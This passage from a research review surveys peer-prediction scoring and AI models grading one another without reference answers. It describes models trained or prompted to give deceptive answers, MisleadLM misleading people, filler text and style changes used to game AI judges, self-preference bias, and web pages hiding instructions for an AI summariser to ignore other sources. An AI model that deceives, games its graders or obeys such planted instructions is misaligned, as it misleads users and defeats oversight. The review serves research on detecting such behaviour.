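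This is a numerical form of output agreement, and it has the same weakness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and each of these is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. The method therefore relies on recruiting people with strong track records on questions that did have answers.

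A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. The chance is higher if the opponents all search in the same places.

In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose answers could later be checked. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes, and both were more accurate than forecasts from people who were not rewarded for accuracy. In the second study, teams of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on a ranking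 that Karger and colleagues consider sound even in hindsight, but no one could score it directly.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival. They would also use forecasters' predictions of one another's judgements to assess which questions are worth asking, which explanations are insightful and which policies would most reduce the risk. The first study supports this only indirectly, because careful forecasters could plausibly get close to the answers to its questions. On a question about the year 2100, two skilled teams could agree closely and both be wrong.

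The forecasters' skill probably matters a lot. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts, with participants from an online work platform. In every group, the average error was larger than random guessing would produce.

### What the participants understood

Gao and colleagues made sure that their players understood the payments. Players worked through an 11-page tutorial and had to score at least 80% on a quiz, which 79% of those who tried eventually passed. Some understood the payment rule well enough to exploit it. They later explained that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears after noticing that other players were more likely to receive them.

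Participants in the truth-serum experiments received much less explanation. They were told that honesty would pay, but not how the formula worked. Weaver and Prelec think that more detail could confuse people or encourage them to game the system. Neville and Williams checked only whether participants knew what share of them would receive a bonus. In the ordinary truth-serum group, 96% knew, compared with 76% of those who received part of the bonus midway. People may therefore have trusted the promise without understanding why honesty should pay.

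The truth serum improved honesty only modestly over flat pay when people had no financial reason to lie. In Weaver and Prelec's first two experiments, it reduced claims to know invented items by 6 and 11 percentage points. The reductions were 28 and 39 points when participants also received a bonus for every claim. The truth serum may therefore be most useful where people stand to gain from a false answer, provided that its payments outweigh that gain.

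The predictions also make surveys longer, but Weaver and Prelec point out that a researcher could collect them from a small random group and use them to score everyone else.

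## How is peer prediction applied to free text written by AI?

In most of the schemes so far, graders choose from a short list of reports, so the designer can count how often two reports match. Language models usually answer in paragraphs, and two good paragraphs almost never match word for word. Suppose one reviewer of a research paper writes that "the method was tried on only two datasets" and another writes that "the evidence is too thin for such a broad claim". They have noticed much the same flaw, but output agreement would not reward them because their wording differs.

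The more advanced rules have the same difficulty. The determinant score needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible reports, which is impractical when a report can be any paragraph. With the Bayesian truth serum, each reviewer would have to predict how many others will write each possible review.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, returned to the original rule of Miller and colleagues and used a language model to estimate how likely each report is given another. Without the model, the designer would need to know these probabilities.

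### Letting a language model make the forecast

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

To score Ann's review of a paper, Lu and colleagues put her review in a language model's prompt and calculate the probability the model then gives Ben's review of the same paper. Ann's score is the logarithm of that probability. If she and Ben both point out the same gap in a proof, the model gives his review a higher probability and her score rises. Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the payments cover the effort and the model's forecasts are close to the true probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

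One review can also help predict another for uninteresting reasons, such as a similar writing style or a summary of the same abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite every review in a standard format before scoring it. In a second version, they also put the paper's abstract in the prompt, so that a reviewer gains little by repeating it.

They tested both versions on reviews from ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, by replacing one human review with a review written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Without the abstract, the average score fell by 10.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. With the abstract, it fell by 9.2 and 5.4. The scores of individual reviews varied much more than this. The differences were roughly normally distributed, so the human review would outscore GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. That may be enough to encourage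 good reviewing on average, but it is a poor basis for judging a single review.

Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were better than the AI ones. This was reasonable for the models they used, but a preference for human reviews would be harder to interpret now.

When a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, Lu and colleagues break Ben's review into separate judgements and prompt the model to rate how strongly Ann's review supports or contradicts each one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Ann's score is the sum of these ratings. This version was less sensitive on the conference reviews, but it works with any chatbot.

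### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same idea to evaluate and train AI models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate language model, called the expert, makes the forecasts, although it may know much less than the participants. The scoring has five steps:

1. Choose one participant's answer as the source and another's as the target.
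2. Calculate the probability that the expert gives to the target without seeing the source.
3. Show the expert the source and calculate the probability of the target again.
4. Give the source a score of log Pr(target given source) − log Pr(target).
5. Repeat this for every pair of answers and every expert, and add up each participant's scores as a source.

A source that raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't matter that the probability of a long answer is always tiny. A source that makes each of the target's 300 tokens 1% more likely scores about 3.

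In the experiments, the expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how each participant tends to answer.

Subtracting log Pr(target) means that an answer scores zero if it doesn't change the expert's prediction of the target. The subtraction doesn't change the source's incentives, because the source can't affect that term. With an ideal expert, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which is 0.013 in natural logarithms for two honest graders in the running example.

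People with more information can predict the answers of people with less, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and students must say how many times it turns. The correct answer is four. The obvious answer, three, is the ratio of the radii and misses the extra turn that comes from travelling around the larger circle. Even the person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that many people will say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

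The scoring formula, however, is symmetric if the expert's probabilities are consistent with one another. The score for predicting answer B from answer A is then the logarithm of Pr(A and B)/(Pr(A) × Pr(B)), which stays the same when A and B are swapped. The better answer can therefore score higher only by helping to predict other participants' answers. Real language models are not perfectly consistent, so two answers can receive different scores even when compared only with each other, but the theory gives no reason to expect the better one to score higher.

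### What the theorems require

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that participants and experts share a common prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. It also assumes that the experts are scored separately on the accuracy of their forecasts, using the logarithmic rule. Answering and forecasting honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

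The proof combines the earlier arguments from proper scoring rules and the data processing inequality. As before, consistently swapping "yes" and "no" can get the same score as answering honestly.

The comparison with other equilibria also assumes that the experts adjust to the participants' strategies. Suppose both graders in the running example always say "good". An expert who realises this gives "good" a probability of 1 before and after seeing the source, so both graders score zero. An expert who still believes the graders are honest would raise the probability from 74% to 78%, and each grader would score 0.058, more than four times the honest average. A language model not trained to make these forecasts could easily make this mistake, although the earlier answers in its prompt may help prevent it.

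The second theorem drops the common prior. It assumes instead that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population of possible priors, and that they don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. The number of each must be at least

(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*).

Here *ε* is the most anyone could gain by deviating, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. On a logarithmic scale, *I*₀ limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, and *L*₀ limits how far an answer's probability can differ between two priors. For this theorem, the designer averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

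The theorem's guarantee requires very large groups of participants and experts. With *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, a multiple-choice question with four options needs about 1,470 of each. If the answer can be any text shorter than 1,024 characters, it needs about 1.6 million of each, and *I*₀ would realistically be far above 1. Smaller groups may still work, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. But most of the experiments used a single expert and a handful of participants, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

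Both theorems are about honesty, not accuracy. A participant that sincerely believes a wrong answer does best by giving it.

### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the reference answers only to check the results.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They then tried to repair the damage using peer prediction. Four copies of the original Llama model answered each question, one of them under instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 0.135 billion parameters. The researchers paired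 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than choosing the pairs with an AI judge (a model that rates each answer directly), even one with 7 billion parameters.

It is impressive that such a small expert could provide a useful training signal. However, three of the four copies were honest, so the honest answers strongly supported one another, and deceptive majorities can reverse the scores. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore knowledge a model already has, but not that it can teach the model anything new.

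### Is a weaker expert better?

In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They then measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

Peer prediction detected deception better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, even when they were more than 100 times its size. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. The advantage of weak experts also appeared when the participants came from different model families, and with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

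Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, while either makes little difference to a capable juror who can work out the answer alone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the target is correct. If a strong expert already gives it a 90% probability, a source can earn at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. If a weak expert starts at 25%, an honest source that raises the probability to 60% earns 0.88, while a deceptive source that lowers it to 10% loses 0.92.

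This explanation could account for scores becoming less informative as experts get stronger, but not for scores starting to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues found that the scores did favour wrong answers when they compared the scores of individual answers with whether the answers were correct. The participants in this test were models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Correlation with correctness, by size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
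|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, possibly because peer prediction rewards agreement more when the answer is rarer. A strong expert already assigns the correct answer a high probability, so a correct source can raise it only slightly and scores little. A wrong source might raise the expert's estimate that a peer will make the same mistake from 2% to 10%, which would earn 1.6 points.

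Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the fact that one of the two variables can only be "correct" or "incorrect". This is at most a small part of the explanation. If the scores followed a normal distribution and perfectly separated equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation would still be 0.80. Having a two-valued variable also can't explain why some of the correlations are negative.

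A further test compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model for all 36 combinations of six experts and six participants. Depending on the combination, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. It scored higher on an average of 73% of questions when the expert was smaller than the participants, and 65% when the expert was the same size or larger. This supports the claim that weaker experts do better, but the exceptions are large. The worst result came from a 3B (3-billion-parameter) expert with 7B participants, and the best came from a 7B expert with 1.5B participants. Of the two 7B experts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74%, the highest of the six, while Mistral-7B averaged 62%.

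The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal, and an expert's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with reference answers and keeping the best one. Without that check, a user can't tell whether their expert is closer to 44% or 81%. The method also takes more computing than an AI judge. Scoring two 8B models on about 37,000 questions with a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, while a judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to rate one model.

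Translation researchers had already found that a grader need not be better than the systems it grades. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) scored translations by the probability that another translation system gave them. This grading system was average or worse at translating most of the languages, yet its rankings agreed with human ratings about as well as BLEU, a standard measure that compares translations with human ones. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), a survey of the field, cites this result but says that the approach's strengths and weaknesses need more research. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, better translators generally made better graders, the opposite of the size effect. But their grader had to judge each translation against the original text, whereas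 Qiu and colleagues' expert can rely on another participant's answer.

### Where the scores track accuracy

Qiu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B as the expert for three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models tended to score higher. The researchers then compared each model's average score with its accuracy in each domain.

| Domains | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
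|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical domains | 0.66 |
| All other domains | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These figures are much higher than those for individual answers, partly because averaging over many questions reduces noise. They also combine differences between models with differences between domains, so a correlation can be high partly because some domains are easier than others.

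In the humanities, the scores had almost no relation to accuracy, and in general knowledge, less accurate answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest that peer prediction detects deception better in science because models' prior beliefs differ less in that domain. Another possible explanation for the general knowledge result is that the expert can predict easy answers without the source, which leaves the source little to add. A high score in the humanities or general knowledge is therefore not evidence that an answer is correct.

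The main models in these experiments date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Current models could be much better at inventing false answers that help predict one another. Instructing Llama to lie convincingly doesn't test this. Experts have improved too, and it is unclear which change matters more.

### Scoring text under attack

A model rewarded for high scores may learn to raise them without improving its answers. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, found that adding the same meaningless sentences to every review significantly raised the marks GPT-4o gave, but not the scores from their own method, GEM. GEM estimates how much information a review shares with another review of the same paper. The other review doesn't have to be especially good. A language model first standardises the style of both reviews,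 and GEM then applies the same formula as Qiu and colleagues' score.

Xu and colleagues used GEM to rank AI models by how well they review research papers. Conferences publish new papers and reviews every year, so the models can't have seen them all during training. Within each family of models, the larger ones tended to score higher.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) present TVD-MI, a method that needs only an AI critic's answers to a question such as "Do these two reports describe the same item?", not token probabilities. The critic compares the candidate text once with another text about the same item and once with a text about a different item. A "yes" for the first pair adds a point, and a "yes" for the second subtracts one.

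This estimates total-variation mutual information (TVD-MI), which measures how much the probabilities of the pairs differ from what they would be if the two texts were unrelated. In the running example, it is half the sum of the absolute values in the Delta matrix, or 0.065. Honest graders earn the same amount on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. TVD-MI is in effect the correlated agreement mechanism for text, with the critic deciding which pairs count as a match.

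*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. It also tests a new version of TVD-MI that splits the comparison texts into separate claims and checks whether the candidate supports each one.

They made some texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict, and checked whether the average score fell. They manipulated others by adding filler, rewriting the style or exaggerating the opinions, and checked whether the average score rose. On the four datasets with suitable human ratings, they also measured how well each method agreed with those ratings.

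| | Correlation with human ratings | Failed to penalise worse texts (37 tests) | Rewarded manipulation (30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, separate claims | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Four AI judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

The AI judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded manipulation in 20 of the 30 tests as a judge but in none as the critic for TVD-MI, so the model itself was not the problem. A model seems harder to manipulate when it is asked whether two texts match than when it is asked how good a text is.

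A method passes a manipulation test if the score doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so an insensitive method can pass easily. This may partly explain TVD-MI's perfect record with whole texts, since it failed to detect 15 of the 37 cases in which the text got worse. The claim-by-claim version's record is more convincing because it detected nearly all 37.

Some of the judges' ratings that looked like mistakes may have been correct. In one test, Xu and colleagues replaced answers to medical questions with answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited context. They counted the replacements as worse, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, rated them more than one standard deviation higher than the originals. A capable model may well write a better answer than the original, even with limited context.

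Only two of the seven datasets used ordinary peers' texts for comparison, and the other five used trusted reference texts. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the methods resist manipulation than of how well they work without a reference answer. On the one peer-based dataset with human ratings, GEM and the claim-by-claim version both had a correlation of about 0.47, while the best judge reached 0.63.

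The theoretical protection against manipulation is also limited. Manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2*ε* if the estimate of mutual information is always within *ε* of the truth. This requires the estimate to stay accurate for every manipulated text, including kinds of text the estimating model has never seen. Xu and colleagues tested a fixed list of manipulations, and they point out that a model in training might discover others.

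### Checking sources claim by claim

AI search engines face a similar problem when they summarise several web pages. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, give the example of someone asking what to do in Paris today. Three pages warn of a severe storm and advise people to stay indoors. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions for the AI to ignore everything else.

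Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, decides which pages to use by scoring each one as follows:

1. Have a language model summarise all the other pages and split the summary into separate claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model decide whether each page supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. Give the page credit when it takes the same position as another page on the same claim, and subtract the agreement between their positions on different claims.
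4. Keep the page only if its average score reaches a threshold.

The system then writes a new summary from the remaining pages. Leaving a page out of the first step prevents its author from choosing the claims used to score it.

The third step applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to claims instead of questions, so a page that supports every claim regardless of the facts scores zero on average. The reward is a place in the summary, so no payment is needed.

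Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims and a low enough threshold, no other strategy does better than careful, honest writing, and writing without checking the facts does strictly worse. They assume the claims are independent of one another, the pages' errors are conditionally independent, and the other pages are informative on average. Pages that copy the same press release would violate the second assumption. In tests on search questions, the method produced more accurate summaries than majority-style methods and was harder to manipulate.

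Specialised pages could be at a disadvantage because the average score is proportional to the share of claims that a page covers. A page that covers a fifth of the claims gets a fifth of the score of an equally accurate page that covers them all. It may miss the threshold unless the designer sets a lower one for it.

A page also gets no credit for a true and important fact that no other page mentions, because the claims used to score it come only from other pages. Qiu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since participants have no incentive to reveal something if they know that nobody else knows it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

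## How well do AI models rank one another?

Researchers who have AI models rank one another usually do without peer prediction. They take each model's grades at face value and average them. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gives a plain example with five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

1. Every model answers the same 25 questions.
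2. A program removes the models' names and shuffles the answers separately for each grader.
3. Every model ranks all five answers to each question, including its own.
4. An answer earns five points for a first place and one for a last place, and a model's score is its average over all questions and graders.

After five runs, Claude had 3.49 points, Grok 3.38, Gemini 2.96, ChatGPT 2.86 and Mistral 2.33. The five scores always average 3, so they only compare the models with one another and would not change if all five improved equally. Khan also stresses that the scores measure which answers the models prefer, which may not be the correct ones.

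### Weighting graders by their own standing

Some models are presumably better graders than others. Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, give more weight to the graders whose own answers score well. Their system works in rounds:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Pick a model at random to write a question, and keep the question if the models rate it highly enough.
3. Have every model answer the question and grade all the answers, including its own.
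4. Score each answer by the weighted average of its grades.
5. Update each model's average score over all rounds so far.
6. Divide each model's average by the sum of all the averages. The results are the weights for the next round, which starts at step 2.

This makes the definition of a good grader circular, since a good grader is one whose answers good graders rate highly. The weights can still be found, because reapplying the rule eventually stops changing them. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares models' values with a similar rule, illustrates this with a process in which one model at a time serves as judge. The model whose answer the current judge rates highest becomes the next judge, and a model's weight is the share of the time it spends as judge.

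Nothing in the loop depends on which answers are correct. Suppose that three models share one view of what makes a good answer and two models share another. Each model gives 5 points to answers from its own group and 2 to the rest. With equal weights, the larger group scores 3.8 and the smaller one 3.2. The larger group therefore gets more weight, which raises its scores further. Its share of the weight grows from 60% to 67%, and the scores settle at 4 and 3. This happens even if the smaller group is right. Loi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call it an "echo chamber".

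In a 40-round test, the system ranked 12 open models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 0.63 with their ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a single judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. This comparison supports using more graders, but it doesn't test whether weighting them helps. The weights may not matter much, since a model that averages 4.5 points gets only 1.5 times the weight of one that averages 3. Twelve models is also a very small sample, and by a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

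### Do peer scores match known answers?

In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, graded one another's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the reference answers. The paper weights all graders equally and excludes each model's grades of itself. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

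Models with higher peer scores were generally more accurate. The correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. The scores that models gave themselves correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.54 on TruthfulQA.

Grades of single answers were much less reliable. The models also graded answers to 420 questions they had written, and the scores of two graders correlated at 0.61 on average. One researcher rated 540 of these answers, and those ratings correlated at 0.52 with the average peer scores. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of this noise from a ranking of the models.

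The ranking also depends on how the grades are combined. When Margalit and colleagues converted the same grades into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, the rank correlation with the original order was only 0.76. The models also wrote some of the same questions, so the set was less varied than its size suggests. Six models wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia.

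### Comparison with human votes

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared peer rankings with human preferences. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models ranked one another's anonymous answers. The best of the voting rules they tried was Kemeny–Young, which orders the models so that the ranking contradicts as few of the graders' pairwise preferences as possible.

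The human preferences came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These voters had not seen the study's answers, so the researchers could compare the peer rankings only with the site's leaderboards.

| Correlation with the human leaderboard | Ranking by accuracy | Ranking by peers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.31 | 0.91 |
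| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | – | 0.91 |

Gao and colleagues say that peer ranking beat accuracy on every benchmark, but accuracy did slightly better on MMLU. Accuracy may have done badly on GSM8K because strong models get nearly all of its questions right, so their scores differ mostly by chance. With only six models, even a measured correlation of 0.94 could reflect a true value as low as about 0.55.

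On individual questions, the models' rankings matched the leaderboard only weakly. For a set of general questions written by GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.37, and it was negative for at least a quarter of the questions. Some of these mismatches are probably not mistakes, because the leaderboard gives the same order for every question, while a weaker model sometimes writes the best answer.

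### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's bias is two places.

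In one study, eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and ranked the anonymous answers. Each model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large.

A model may rate its own answers higher than other judges do without favoring them because they are its own. If it rates a certain treatment as best, it will recommend that treatment and approve of any answer that does the same. The measure can't show whether the model or the other judges are right about the treatment.

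Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring points of the scale. This suggests that self-preference depends a lot on how an answer is written, although picking story elements is very different from giving medical advice.

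Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made it. All ten judges showed this pattern.

Not all models favour their own answers. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight did, nine marked their own answers down and three did neither.

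### Names, position and strictness

Revealing which model wrote an answer can distort grades in other ways. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the name "Claude" raised an answer's ratings and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. False names shifted preference scores by as much as 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. True names had a much smaller effect in the medical study, where they reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, true names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

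It is therefore sensible to hide the models' names and leave out self-grades, which can decide which model ranks first. On a set of mathematics questions in Gao and colleagues' study, the newest GPT-4o came first when self-rankings were included, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when they weren't. The winner changed even under Kemeny–Young, a method of combining rankings that the researchers say greatly reduces self-preference.

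Models can still favour related models when self-grades are left out. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found signs of this in nine of 12 pairings among models based on Qwen. Half of Gao and colleagues' panel were versions of GPT-4o, so such a preference could have affected their ranking with or without the self-grades.

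An answer's position may also affect its score. When Margalit and colleagues stopped shuffling the answers, the model listed first gained 0.39 points. The same model was always first, so its answers may have contributed to the gain. Shuffling is easy and prevents any position effect from favoring one model.

Strict graders have a limited effect on the ranking because each one grades every model except itself. In a group of 12, a model that grades one point more strictly than average gains about 0.09 points on the others by not grading itself. Correcting for strictness moved no model by more than two places.

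### Estimating each judge's reliability

Instead of assuming that good answerers are good judges, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate reliability from the judgments themselves. Each model has a quality *s*, and each judge has a sensitivity *γ*. When a judge compares models A and B, the probability that it prefers A is

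1/(1 + e^(−*γ*(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If A's quality is one unit higher than B's, a judge with a sensitivity of 3.5 prefers A 97% of the time. With a sensitivity of 1, the figure is 73%, and with 0.05 it is 51%, barely better than chance. The method finds the qualities and sensitivities that make the observed choices most probable, much as the Dawid–Skene model does for labels. Judges whose choices fit the overall order get a high sensitivity and more influence over that order.

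Treating all judges as equal can produce false confidence. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, collecting more comparisons narrowed the margins of error but didn't remove the errors caused by ignoring differences between judges, so the true values fell outside those margins more and more often.

On Chatbot Arena data for 20 early chatbots, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. Xu and colleagues note that the method correctly moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the difference is too small to show which was better.

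The gain was larger with six poor judges and two good ones, where the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. These correlations are with the method's own ranking from the full data, which favours the method somewhat.

A high sensitivity means that a judge agrees with the emerging consensus, not that it is correct. The model also assumes that judges make independent errors. In the mixed panel, the two judges that the researchers had picked in advance as good got the highest sensitivities, which the researchers count as a success. Both were made by Moonshot AI, so some of their apparent reliability may be agreement with each other.

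### Picking one answer instead of ranking models

Peer grades can also help a group of models give better answers. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-PeerReview, a system in which four small open models each answer a question and then grade all four answers. The system returns the answer with the highest average grade. A weighted version estimates each model's grading errors with an adapted Dawid–Skene model.

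| Percentage correct or preferred | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8K | MATH (harder mathematics) | AlpacaEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Best single model on each dataset | 75.3 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 65.9 |
| Peer grades, averaged | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Peer grades, weighted | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

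Averaged peer grades beat the best single model by 4.7 points. Someone who knew which model to use for each dataset could get about two thirds of this gain, mainly by using Llama for trivia. Finding out which model to use normally takes reference answers, but peer grading did it without any.

The way the models graded mattered far more than the weights, which added only 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues showed each judge three answers at a time, then the same three in reverse order, and averaged the six grades that each answer received. On a sample of the questions, this method scored 66.8%, compared with 59.7% when the judges saw one answer at a time, but it took about four times as much computing.

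When models grade each other on a single question, the grades have little chance to average out, and the top grades may be equal. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), which applies peer grading to medical questions, ties occurred in about 15% of cases.

### What should a grader see?

Seeing other answers helped Chen and colleagues' judges, but other people's opinions can also sway a judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answer twice, once on its own and once alongside opinions on the question from six named, fictional people. These opinions were all right, all wrong or evenly split between right and wrong.

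On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when all six people were right and lower when all were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges did the reverse, perhaps because an imprecise answer looks worse next to six correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Averaging the judges' ratings could hide these shifts, and replacing one judge could change the result.

The models were also easy to mislead when answering questions themselves. On TruthfulQA, they endorsed the wrong claim about 33% of the time after reading six wrong opinions, compared with 14% when they simply answered again.

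Guerra and colleagues did not show judges one another's grades, but their results are a good reason to hide them. If each judge adjusts to the earlier grades, an early mistake can spread through the panel, and the later grades add little new evidence. Judges need to see the competing answers to rank them, but they don't need to know who wrote them or what anyone else thought of them.

### Questions that no model can answer

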